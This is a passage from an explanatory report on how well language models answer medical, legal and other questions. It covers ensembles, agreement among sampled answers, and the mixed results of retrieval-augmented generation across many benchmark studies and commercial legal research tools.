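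Adding physicians improved the results further, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may miss fewer diagnoses that a physician would catch. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* shows the same contrast between people and models on 945 medical image questions. People averaged 49.4%, but their majority vote was right on 90.8%, so their errors must have been widely scattered. A vote of the four best models did no better than the best of them alone, at just under 60%.

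Learned weights have helped weak models a little. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering*, set each model's weight using questions with known answers. The weighted vote beat the best single model by 3.8 points on MedMCQA and 0.6 on PubMedQA, and tied with it on MedQA. But its MedMCQA score was only 35.8%. GPT-4 alone scored 71% on a sample of 200 questions, so switching to a stronger model would have improved accuracy far more than weighting the weak ones did.

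A second model can also check the first model's answers. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen 2.5 14B were also self-consistent errors of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, though this is a strict test because the second model had to repeat the same mistake every time. When they gave the first model's answer to a second model and used both models' hidden states, the score for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The method needs labelled answers for training and access to the models' internals, which most users of a commercial service don't have.

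### Reading agreement as evidence

How well agreement among samples predicts a correct answer depends on the subject and the model. In Althoubi's tests of the smaller Qwen3 with reasoning on, agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500 but 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA figure was almost the same with reasoning off. In Ding's data, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on 77% of the GPQA results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results and 52% of all results, so high agreement gave little reason for more trust. High agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1 mini with a chain of thought, where the error rate was 28% when agreement was high and 42% overall.

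Agreement among a model's samples is least informative when the model has little knowledge of the subject. Althoubi estimates the share of questions a model answers from knowledge as K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c), where a is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, and treats the rest as guesses. Bahuguna tested Llama 3 8B on GPQA and found an accuracy of 27.3%. By this estimate, K is 3% and nearly nine tenths of the model's right answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, which may be why agreement among its samples was uninformative in Bahuguna's test.

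Agreement from a second model is better evidence than agreement from a repeated sample, but weaker than a second independent opinion. Suppose two models are each right on 75% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be right 96% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36 and they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, an agreed answer would be right 89% of the time, and the models would agree on a wrong answer nearly four times as often.

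Disagreement can still be a useful warning if a more accurate model is available. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the questions with low agreement to Claude Opus 4.8. This scored 11.4 points higher than passing on random questions at the same cost. Ding simulated a similar arrangement on GPQA with GPT-4.1 as the fallback. It did worse than using GPT-4.1 mini for everything, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on those questions.

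## Does retrieval improve medical answers?

Retrieval improves medical answers when the model lacks a fact and the search finds it. On exam questions, strong models can usually supply the fact without it, and ordinary retrieval has made several of them slightly less accurate. Retrieval has several steps, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

### From document to citation

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) describe in detail a typical system they built to answer questions from a 156-page German guideline on oral cancer.

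Their program first cut the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens, each overlapping the next by 64. Cutting can separate a statement from the text that completes it. For example, one passage of a drug reference might warn against taking simvastatin with strong CYP3A4 blockers, while another lists those blockers. If a search returns only the first passage, the retrieved text won't show that clarithromycin is one of them. Longer passages keep more of the text together but also include more text irrelevant to the question.

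An embedding model then turned each passage and each question into a list of numbers, called a vector. The system compared the question's vector q with a passage's vector d by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

A similarity score near 1 means the two texts cover similar topics, but a passage can cover the same topic as a question without answering it. Embedding models also accept only a limited length of text, so shortening a long case history to fit may remove the finding that decides the diagnosis.

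Vollmer and colleagues ran a second search with the word-matching formula BM25, which is good at finding an exact drug name but can miss a passage on "hypertension" when the question says "high blood pressure". They merged the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{vector}}(d)}+\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{BM25}}(d)}$$

A passage ranked third by both methods scores 0.0317, while one ranked first by one method and tenth by the other scores 0.0307. Merging therefore favours passages that both methods rate fairly well, and may drop a good passage that only one method finds.

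A slower model, called a reranker, then processed the question together with each of the top 20 passages, and the system kept the best five. Keeping too few passages can leave out a fact the answer needs, while keeping many adds unrelated text. Some systems narrow the search with a rule. For example, the system in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* searches only a drug's own entry if the question names that drug. Such a rule presumably has no effect when the program fails to recognise the drug's name.

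The program then pastes the chosen passages into the prompt. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) observed that accuracy depended on the relevant passage's position among the others. This effect is known as "lost in the middle" because models tend to make less use of text in the middle of a long prompt. Finally, the model writes its answer and cites its sources. It may overlook a relevant passage, rely on an irrelevant one, or cite a source that doesn't support the statement or doesn't exist.

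### What the experts found at each step

For the Yale study *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025, revised 2026), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had medical experts check these steps by hand. They used 100 questions that patients had put to doctors online and 100 in the style of the US licensing exams. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. Nine medical students judged the passages and citations, and nine residents or clinical fellows judged the answers, without knowing which had used retrieval. Together they made 80,482 judgements.

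For each question, the experts worked from a list of about ten must-have statements, the facts that an adequate answer needs. Doctors had written the lists for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o had drawn those for the exam questions from explanations that experts had written.

The system searched about 55 million passages from medical abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and returned 16 for each question. Only 21.8% of these passages supported at least one must-have statement. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. On average, the 16 passages together covered 40.7% of a question's must-have statements.

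This is a strict standard, since a passage can be accurate and on topic without containing a required fact. But the search also did worse on exam questions (15.5% of passages relevant) than on patients' questions (28.1%), possibly because exam questions often describe symptoms without naming the disease. The most useful passage may be about a disease the question never mentions, so its vector need not be close to the question's.

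The models then made poor use of what the search had found. More than half of the retrieved passages they cited were irrelevant, and GPT-4o left about half of the relevant ones uncited, while Llama left out nearly three quarters. In addition, 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's matched none of the retrieved passages. The researchers looked up a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

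With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers in which every statement was factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. An answer had about 20 statements on average, and one false statement was enough to fail it. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by less than 2 points for both models. GPT-4o's 6-point drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and some of that could be chance. The experts also agreed only moderately about what was factual. The results are therefore better evidence that retrieval did not improve accuracy than that it reduced it.

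GPT-4o's statements were factual 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant passage and 97.1% when they cited a relevant one. For Llama, the figures were 85.3% and 94.0%. The passages may not have caused all of this difference, because hard questions may lead to both poor passages and false statements. In some answers, though, the error clearly came from the passages. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer. GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose to measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug but did not address safety.

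Retrieval also made models leave things out. Kim and colleagues checked how fully each answer covered the must-have statements, and grouped them by what had happened to the evidence:

| Evidence for the must-have statement | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
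| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The first two rows are hard to interpret because a model that mentions a fact is also more likely to cite a source for it. The last row doesn't have this problem, because which statements fall into it depends on the search, which ran before the model wrote anything. When the search missed the evidence for a fact, Llama was 7 points less likely to cover that fact than with no passages. The retrieved text seems to have led the model to leave out facts it would otherwise have included.

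### Repairing the pipeline

Kim and colleagues then tried two known remedies. The first rewrites the search query. The model answers the question without retrieval, giving its reasoning, and the system searches with that reasoning instead of the question. If the reasoning names the likely disease, the search can find passages about it. The second is a filter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they trained on the experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages. If the filter discards everything, the model answers without any passages, so some of the filter's benefit comes from not using retrieval when the search has failed.

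The usual pipeline and the improved one were each compared with using no retrieval, on 2,374 questions from five medical exam sets that had not been used to design the remedies. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Usual pipeline | Rewriting and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
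| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

The usual pipeline lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 points, more than chance would explain, but its 1-point loss with the improved pipeline could be due to chance. Each remedy also helped Llama 3.1 8B when used alone, by 4.8 points for rewriting and 3.9 for filtering.

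The usual pipeline raised Llama's accuracy by 2.1 points on average, but results varied widely between exams. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on MedMCQA and fell by 3.6 on MedQA. MedMCQA's questions are short and often ask for a single fact, so they probably resemble the passages that answer them more closely than MedQA's long patient descriptions do.

The researchers also tested the models on 1,278 published cases from the JAMA journals, each with four options for the diagnosis or the next step. The usual pipeline lowered all four models' scores, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 5.0 for GPT-5.4, which scored 85.4% without retrieval. With rewriting and filtering, the smaller Llama gained 5.0 points, the larger one 3.5 and GPT-4o 2.0, while GPT-5.4 still lost 1.0.

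Rewriting depends on the model's first guess, which can misdirect the search. In one case about a child, the model's reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, and the search returned passages about that infection but none about ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. Experts examined 27 of the JAMA cases and found that the top eight passages were all irrelevant in six cases with the improved pipeline and in five with the usual one. More than a third of the passages that Llama cited were still irrelevant after filtering, so readers couldn't rely on its citations even though its accuracy had improved.

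Retrieval did better on real patient records. Kim and colleagues gave two Llama models the notes from 2,019 hospital dermatology consultations, cut off before the doctor's assessment, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. The smaller model's first diagnosis was right in 44% of cases without retrieval, 52% with the usual pipeline and 55% with the improved one. The larger model gained 5.3 points with the improved pipeline but showed no clear gain with the usual one. Privacy rules kept the records on the hospital's own computers, so the study couldn't test whether GPT-5.4 would also gain. Dermatologists reviewed 40 of the smaller model's lists and found that it had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, with or without retrieval.

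### Why stronger models gain less

Retrieval corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, so its net effect depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose, for illustration, that it corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy would gain 10 percentage points and lose 5, for a net gain of 5. A model that starts at 90% would gain 2 and lose 9, for a net loss of 7.

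Rates of about 11% and 5.5% would reproduce the exam results of the weakest and strongest models in the Yale tests, but not of every model in between. At those rates, GPT-4o would have lost 1.5 points, but it gained 0.2. Real rates surely differ between models, and a stronger model may be better at ignoring a bad passage, but applying the same two rates to every model explains most of the pattern. This also suggests that retrieval is unlikely to help newer models on these exams. At the 96.9% that GPT-6.1 Sol scored on MedQA, retrieval would have to repair wrong answers at 31 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to break even.

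Kim and colleagues give a similar explanation. Strong models have already learned most of the established medicine in textbooks and abstracts, so retrieved passages add little, while misleading ones can still make answers worse. They recommend testing any retrieval system against the same model without retrieval, and repeating the test when the model, the document collection or the purpose changes. They studied only systems that search once per question, not ones in which the model directs the search.

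*MRAG* (2026), a benchmark covering four groups of medical tasks in English and Chinese, reports the opposite pattern. Retrieval helped in all four groups, and larger models gained more. Both findings could be true. Larger models are probably better at using retrieved passages, but they need them for fewer questions on a standard exam.

### The favourable evidence

Most published comparisons favour retrieval. Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) pooled biomedical studies in a meta-analysis, *Improving large language model applications in biomedicine with retrieval-augmented generation*, and found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of systems with retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). The odds are successes divided by failures. If success means a right answer, an odds ratio of 1.35 would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 90% to 92%.

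Those conversions assume that the same odds ratio applies at every level of accuracy, but the strongest models in the Yale study lost accuracy, which suggests that it doesn't. The pooled figure is an average over different tasks, systems and measures of success, and it predates GPT-5.4. Wu reviewed how researchers evaluate medical retrieval systems and found that their methods vary so much that studies are hard to compare. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes one study in which retrieval eliminated made-up content from answers about radiology contrast agents, and another in which it made two of three models less accurate on antibiotics for preventing heart infections.

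In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 449 cardiology board questions, and all 14 scored higher with retrieval. The questions come from a paid service, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. Llama 3.1 8B gained 32.6 points, but part of that gain had nothing to do with cardiology. Without retrieval, it scored only about 25% because it tended to answer A, and retrieval corrected that tendency. GPT-4o rose from 80.9% to 84.9% and DeepSeek-R1 from 86.9% to 88.1%, but both gains could be due to chance.

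With retrieval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.0%. In the Yale study's exams, GPT-4o started with nearly the same accuracy but gained almost nothing from retrieval. Retrieval must have corrected at least 40% of Claude's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 9.4 points, and more if it also spoiled some right ones. The document collection probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Tarabanis and colleagues had each model rewrite the query, then searched 123 cardiology guidelines and textbooks. A small collection chosen for the subject excludes unrelated topics such as comic-book characters.

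The oral-cancer system had an even easier search because a single guideline contained every answer. For 92% of the questions, the five passages it retrieved included the one it needed. Vollmer and colleagues asked five models 50 questions with and without the guideline, and had a language model score the answers without telling it which ones had used retrieval. With retrieval, the share of answers with made-up or false content fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose by 0.64 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gains were clear for the three weaker models but small or uncertain for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.

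The fall from 42% to 4% may overstate the improvement a doctor would notice. The prompt asked models to state the grade of each recommendation where possible, and about a third of the questions were about grades and levels of evidence. A model without the guideline had to recall these details or invent them. Human experts also scored the answers and found a similar gain in accuracy, but 98.5% of the time they could tell which answers had used the guideline, so their ratings may have been biased towards retrieval.

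Even so, made-up content became rarer in all five models, including the two whose accuracy barely changed. A strong model can give the right recommendation but attach a false grade or reference to it, and a multiple-choice exam would count that answer as correct.

### Questions the model cannot answer from memory

Exam questions understate the value of retrieval, because they test settled knowledge that strong models have mostly learned. Xiong and colleagues showed this in 2024 with MIRAGE, the first large medical benchmark for retrieval, which combines three exam sets with two sets of questions about research findings. One of the research sets is PubMedQA without the abstracts that normally accompany its questions. They searched using only the question, not the answer options, because a doctor with a real question has no options. The models reasoned step by step both with and without retrieval.

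| Test | GPT-4, without → with retrieval | GPT-3.5, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 89.4% → 87.2% | 72.9% → 75.5% |
| MedQA | 84.0% → 82.8% | 65.0% → 66.6% |
| MedMCQA | 69.9% → 66.7% | 55.3% → 58.0% |
| PubMedQA, no abstracts | 39.6% → 70.6% | 36.0% → 67.4% |
| BioASQ, yes or no | 84.3% → 92.6% | 74.3% → 90.3% |

With retrieval, GPT-4 lost accuracy on all three exams but gained 31 points on PubMedQA. Each PubMedQA question asks what one particular study found, which even a broadly trained model is unlikely to get right without seeing the study. Without retrieval, GPT-4 scored 39.6%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The paper's headline gain of "up to 18%" is GPT-3.5's relative improvement in average accuracy over all five question sets. The absolute gain is 10.9 percentage points, most of it from the research questions.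 Both models are long out of date, but the contrast between exam and research questions remains useful.

PubMedQA is also an unusually easy test of retrieval. Retrieval depends on the collection containing the answer, and PubMedQA's questions come from abstracts in PubMed, the database of biomedical papers that the system searched. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 search medical textbooks instead, its accuracy on these questions fell to about 30%, below its score without retrieval.

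Questions about new drugs, updated guidelines and a hospital's own protocols resemble the PubMedQA questions more than the exam questions. A model can't have learned an unpublished protocol or a guideline that appeared after its training, so retrieval has few right answers to spoil. If the model answered only 25% of such questions correctly without retrieval, the illustrative rates used above would give a gain of 12.5 points. The repair rate should be higher than 20% if the collection includes the right document. For an updated guideline, however, the search may return the old version.

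Retrieval also takes fewer resources than training to keep a model up to date. Adding a document means splitting it into passages and computing a vector for each, while *Improving accuracy of GPT-3/4 results on biomedical data* (Soong, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) notes that training a model on specialised literature takes considerable resources. Training may also fail to carry over to related cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* describes MINT, a system trained to diagnose rare diseases. MINT named the right disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its training data, but in only 7.0% when it was not. A system with retrieval scored 13.8% on those unfamiliar diseases, about twice MINT's rate, but was still wrong about six times out of seven.

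Few studies directly test retrieval on new information. Kim and colleagues cite one in which models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs, but note that benchmarks rarely include new guidelines, local protocols or a patient's own records. The German cancer guideline dates from March 2021, years before the models that Vollmer and colleagues tested, so it doesn't count as new information. The case for retrieval on new information therefore rests mainly on the argument that a model can't recall information it wasn't trained on, and on indirect tests such as PubMedQA.

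### Did the search fail, or the model?

A retrieval system may answer wrongly because the search missed the evidence or because the model misused it, and these problems have different remedies. Sivakumar and colleagues designed RAG-X to tell them apart and tested it on 59 questions about US guidelines for preventive care, using systems that retrieved three passages per question. Retrieval raised accuracy from 35% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 69% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 50% to 54% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama and Gemma were also less accurate with the whole guideline document in the prompt (54% and 61%, respectively) than with three retrieved passages.

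For the best system, which used Llama, RAG-X checked whether any retrieved passage contained the reference answer, and had another language model judge whether Llama's answer kept to the passages. The combinations give four outcomes:

| | Answer kept to the passages | Answer did not keep to them |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contained the reference answer | "Effective use": 29 questions (49.2%) | "Information blindness": 5 (8.5%) |
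| Passages did not contain it | "Lucky guess": 20 (33.9%) | "Correct rejection": 5 (8.5%) |

The search missed the answer on 25 questions, while the model failed to use a retrieved answer on only five, so a developer improving this system should work on the search first. The overall accuracy of 71% doesn't distinguish between these two failures. It is also about 14 points higher than the share of questions for which the search found the answer. When the search didn't find the answer, any correct response must have come from what the model learned in training or from text that the check did not recognise as an answer.

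The name "lucky guess" is misleading, though. Sivakumar and colleagues describe these as correct answers, but they sort the questions without checking whether the answers were correct. The system got 42 questions right, while "effective use" and "lucky guess" together cover 49, so at least seven of those 49 answers were wrong. The test for whether a passage contains the answer relies on similar wording or meaning. It may miss passages that support the answer in other terms, so some of the 20 "lucky guesses" could be properly supported. Because the method needs a reference answer for every question, it can help a developer find the step to repair, but it can't warn a doctor when the retrieved passages don't support a particular answer.

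## Does retrieval help in law, finance and science?

In law, retrieval clearly helps with questions about what one provision says, but helps much less with questions that require applying many provisions to a set of facts. The gain depends on whether the collection contains the answer, whether a search using the question's wording finds it, and whether the model could already answer correctly without retrieval. Only some of the legal studies can show a gain, because the others did not test the same models without retrieval.

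### Questions about a single provision

In *Legal-DC*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested language models with and without retrieval on questions about Chinese law. They collected 480 laws and regulations on business activity and had a language model draft ten questions about each. Students of law and legal informatics removed weak questions and added some of their own, leaving 2,475. Qwen3-max scored 45.3% without retrieval and 52.3% to 59.6% with it, depending on which of four retrieval systems was used. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 40.2% without retrieval and 50.2% to 57.9% with the same four systems.

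These gains of 7 to 18 points are larger than most on medical exams, but the test favours retrieval. Every question came from a document in the collection, so the answer was always available to retrieve. The score also appears to depend on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer that follows the wording of the law. A model that knew the rule but paraphrased it could lose points, and retrieval would recover them without adding any knowledge.

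A model can use the wrong clause even when the right one is in the prompt. One question was who draws up standard contract templates. The search returned the correct article, which gives the task to market regulators at provincial level or above. It also returned an article on second-hand car sales, which gives the task to a national agency, and the model based its answer on that article. Another question was whether people who buy small drones must register under their real names. The search matched the word "purchase" and returned rules on buying chemicals that can be used to make drugs. The model still answered correctly, presumably from what it had learned in training.

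How the system splits the documents also matters, because statutes come in numbered articles. With Qwen3-max, splitting them by both article and paragraph, instead of by paragraph alone, raised the share of questions for which the search found the right text from 78.0% to 85.2%, and the model's score from 59.6% to 63.7%.

### How much depends on the search

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, measured how much the choice of retriever matters compared with the choice of model. They cut a handbook for criminal judges in the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages. They then wrote 100 questions, each meant to need one particular passage, and avoided that passage's wording where they could. They tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. These are the averages over the two language models:

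| Embedding model | Search found the intended passage | Answer correct | Answer supported by the retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76.5% | 91.5% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 74.0% | 87.0% |

Changing the embedding model moved accuracy by up to 20 points. Changing the language model moved it by 1.6 points, which could be chance.

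Butler and Butler also classified each error by cause. If the retrieved passages did not support an answer, they called it a hallucination, even if it was correct, because a lawyer could not verify it. If the passages supported a wrong answer, they blamed the search when the intended passage was missing and the model's reasoning when it was there. Hallucinations made up 4% of answers with Kanon 2 and 8.5% and 13% with the other two embedding models, so a failed search seems to cause some of them. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 9 or 10 percentage points higher than Gemini's with the two weaker embedding models, but the rates did not clearly differ with Kanon 2.

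Without a closed-book baseline, these figures don't show how much retrieval added. A rough calculation suggests that the models could often answer correctly without the intended passage. If they were right every time they had it and half the time they didn't, they would score 93% with Kanon 2, 76% with OpenAI's embedding model and 76.5% with Google's, all close to the real results. When they answered correctly without it, they may have used another passage that stated the same rule, or knowledge from training.

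The finding that retrieval matters most also depends on which models Butler and Butler compared. The embedding models differed widely, while both language models were among the strongest available. If one of the language models had been small, the choice of language model would probably have mattered more. Butler and Butler also founded the company that makes Kanon 2 and that sponsored the benchmark.

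Kanon 2 did slightly worse than its rivals in an independent test on Canadian case law. For *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions based on real judgments, some in the style of lawyers and some in the style of lay people. Law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers to the 532 questions. With each embedding model in its best set-up, the top ten results included 41% of the relevant documents for Kanon 2 and 46% for Google's newer Gemini Embedding 2. There is therefore stronger evidence that a good retriever matters than that any one product is best.

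The main Canadian results include no closed-book baseline either, but they compare ordinary retrieval with a search limited to the documents the experts used for their answers. Three models scored 42% to 49% with ordinary retrieval and 58% to 63% with the experts' documents. The score is the share of a model's claims that the expert's answer supports, so a correct extra detail lowers it. A model that reads the same documents as the expert will tend to make the same points, so some of the 14- to 16-point difference may reflect closer agreement with the expert rather than better legal advice.

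Between 20% and 29% of the models' claims had no support in the documents. Zhao and colleagues read 50 of these claims and judged that roughly half were errors, such as misapplied legal tests, and that most of the others were reasonable summaries or background. They estimate that 8% to 29% of all claims were hallucinations, where the upper figure counts every unsupported claim.

One of their examples shows how everyday wording can lead a search to the wrong documents. Someone asks what happens to an ex-partner who keeps coming into their house uninvited, even after a police visit. Two of the systems returned a murder case in which the police had entered the suspect's home without permission. That case also involves police and unwanted entry into a home, but it deals with a different legal problem. Basic systems ranked documents better when questions were written in a lawyer's style than in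 a lay person's. The gap narrowed in systems with added steps, such as having the model draft an answer and using that draft as the search query, probably because the draft contains legal terms.

### Applying the law to a case

German law students preparing for the state examination write a full legal opinion on each practice case. They identify the provisions that apply, set out what each requires, apply them to the facts and reach a conclusion. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, tested 32 models closed-book on 81 such cases in public law, and also tested seven of those models with retrieval. Three language models scored each opinion from 0 to 100 against a reference solution. The facts of a case cite about four provisions and the solution about 52, so a model must identify most of the relevant law itself.

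Without retrieval, the seven models scored between 22.0 and 43.8. Zubaer and colleagues tested eight retrieval methods on 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law. The weakest method found 3.5% of the provisions that the solutions cite and the best found 23.9%, partly because it returned 50 passages instead of ten. Retrieval improved no model's score by more than 4.1 points. Three of the seven models did not reliably improve with any method, and one lost 2.5 points with the simplest method.

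To estimate the benefit of a near-perfect search, the researchers put the text of the provisions cited in the solution into the prompt, except for the 9% missing from their collection. Scores rose by 2.2 to 5.9 points. Giving three models only the names of the provisions changed their scores by less than a point, so the wording of the provisions produced the gain. Even with the text in the prompt, every model cited fewer than half of the provisions in the solutions.

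The study also distinguishes between provisions missing from the collection and provisions the search failed to find. A collection of federal law alone held only 54% of the provisions cited in the solutions, because much of what they cite is Bavarian law. Adding Bavarian law raised that to 91% but hardly changed the scores, because the search still missed nearly all of the relevant provisions. Cases describe events that raise legal doctrines, but statutes rarely name those doctrines. In a check of doctrinal terms, they appeared in 0.39% of statute passages and 38.5% of court decisions. Having a model name the likely provisions from memory and then looking them up by number found 9.0% of the cited provisions, more than twice as many as the simplest search.

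Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in applying the law, not obtaining the statutes. That is plausible, but the models may also have lacked doctrine from court decisions and commentaries, which an opinion draws on and the supplied provisions don't contain. Across the 32 models, the ability to recite statutes from memory correlated at 0.92 with the closed-book score. Stronger models do better at both, but the correlation was still 0.75 after the researchers accounted for general capability. A model that has learned the statutes has probably also learned much of the doctrine around them.

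The study has two limitations. Its prompts with and without retrieval also differed in some other instructions. It also did not test the two best closed-book models, Claude Opus 5 (76.4) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (67.1), with retrieval.

Lee, On and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, again with a closed-book baseline. They gave models the facts of 300 Korean civil and administrative cases and asked them to predict the court's order. They scored each answer against a tree of the issues the court decided. In a claim on an accident policy, for example, the top issue is whether the insurer must pay. Below it is whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and below that is whether earlier fainting spells point to an illness instead. An answer earns five points for the right order, up to two for raising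 the issues and up to three for deciding them as the court did.

Retrieval raised the total score by 0.1 to 0.4 points out of ten for the three models tested, with gains in all three parts of the score. Supplying the statutes and precedents the court had cited raised the total by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

A keyword search found only about 4% of the cited authorities, yet it achieved between a third and two thirds of the gain from supplying all of them. Lee and colleagues suspect that legal text of any kind leads a model to reason more like a lawyer, but they did not test this with irrelevant statutes. The German results count against it, because a similarly poor search there raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Alternatively, the search may have done better than the 4% implies. Lee and colleagues mention that at least 25 Supreme Court decisions in their data stand for the same rule on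 fraudulent transfers. A search may therefore return a decision that states the right rule and still count as a miss.

### Research tools that lawyers pay for

None of these benchmarks tests the commercial products that lawyers use, such as those from LexisNexis, which advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products with 202 questions fixed in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the point or gave no authority for its main claims.

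LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on at least 17%, about half Westlaw's rate, but it gave complete answers to fewer than 40% of the questions. More than 40% of its complete answers therefore contained a hallucination, compared with about 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

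All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. GPT-4 is close to a proper baseline for Westlaw's tool, which appears to run on it, but the products also have their own prompts and checks, so retrieval may not account for the whole difference. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) attributes Westlaw's high hallucination rate partly to its longer answers. Under this definition, a single false statement fails an answer, and a longer answer has more chances to include one.

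Many of the errors involved real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the search matched the judge's name to the plaintiff's, William Luther. In a trial run, the same product explained abortion law using a test that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a real case that describes it. A link to a real case makes such an answer look trustworthy, and the reader has to open the case to find the mistake, which takes time. Legal experts in the Canadian study needed two to three hours to write answers to all eight questions, but over an hour per question to check the documents that the retrieval systems returned.

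Old law is a particular problem because similarity search finds text on the right topic, whether or not it still applies. An overruled judgment can match a question as well as the judgment that replaced it, and a statute from the wrong state can match as well as one from the right state.

The rates of 17% to 33% are for products from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool. Errors still occur, though. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief is not enough to estimate how often current products make mistakes.

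### Company filings and scientific papers

Retrieval should help in finance under the same conditions as in law and medicine, though this is a prediction from the results in those fields. It should help with a company report published after the model's training, as it should with a new medical guideline, but finding the right figures may be hard. For example, an analyst might ask how much a company spent on capital expenditure last year, which the cash-flow statement may call "purchases of property, plant and equipment". The company's previous report and its competitors' reports have the same line with different numbers. A search by meaning would rate all these passages about equally, so the system also needs to filter by company and year, much as a legal search needs to filter by jurisdiction and date.

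Professional finance exams are more like medical ones. Even a small model answers most of the questions correctly with reasoning switched on, so retrieval can add little, except perhaps an unfamiliar formula or accounting rule.

For science, the closest evidence is the large gain on PubMedQA when the system searched PubMed. But those questions closely follow the wording of the papers that answer them. A researcher's question may use different terms or depend on several papers that disagree. Often no passage states the answer to a hard exam question in physics or chemistry. A search might find the right constant or a similar reaction, but the model would still have to work out the rest, as it did with the German statutes.

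### Why medical exams show small gains

The table compares tasks on which researchers tested the same models with and without retrieval.

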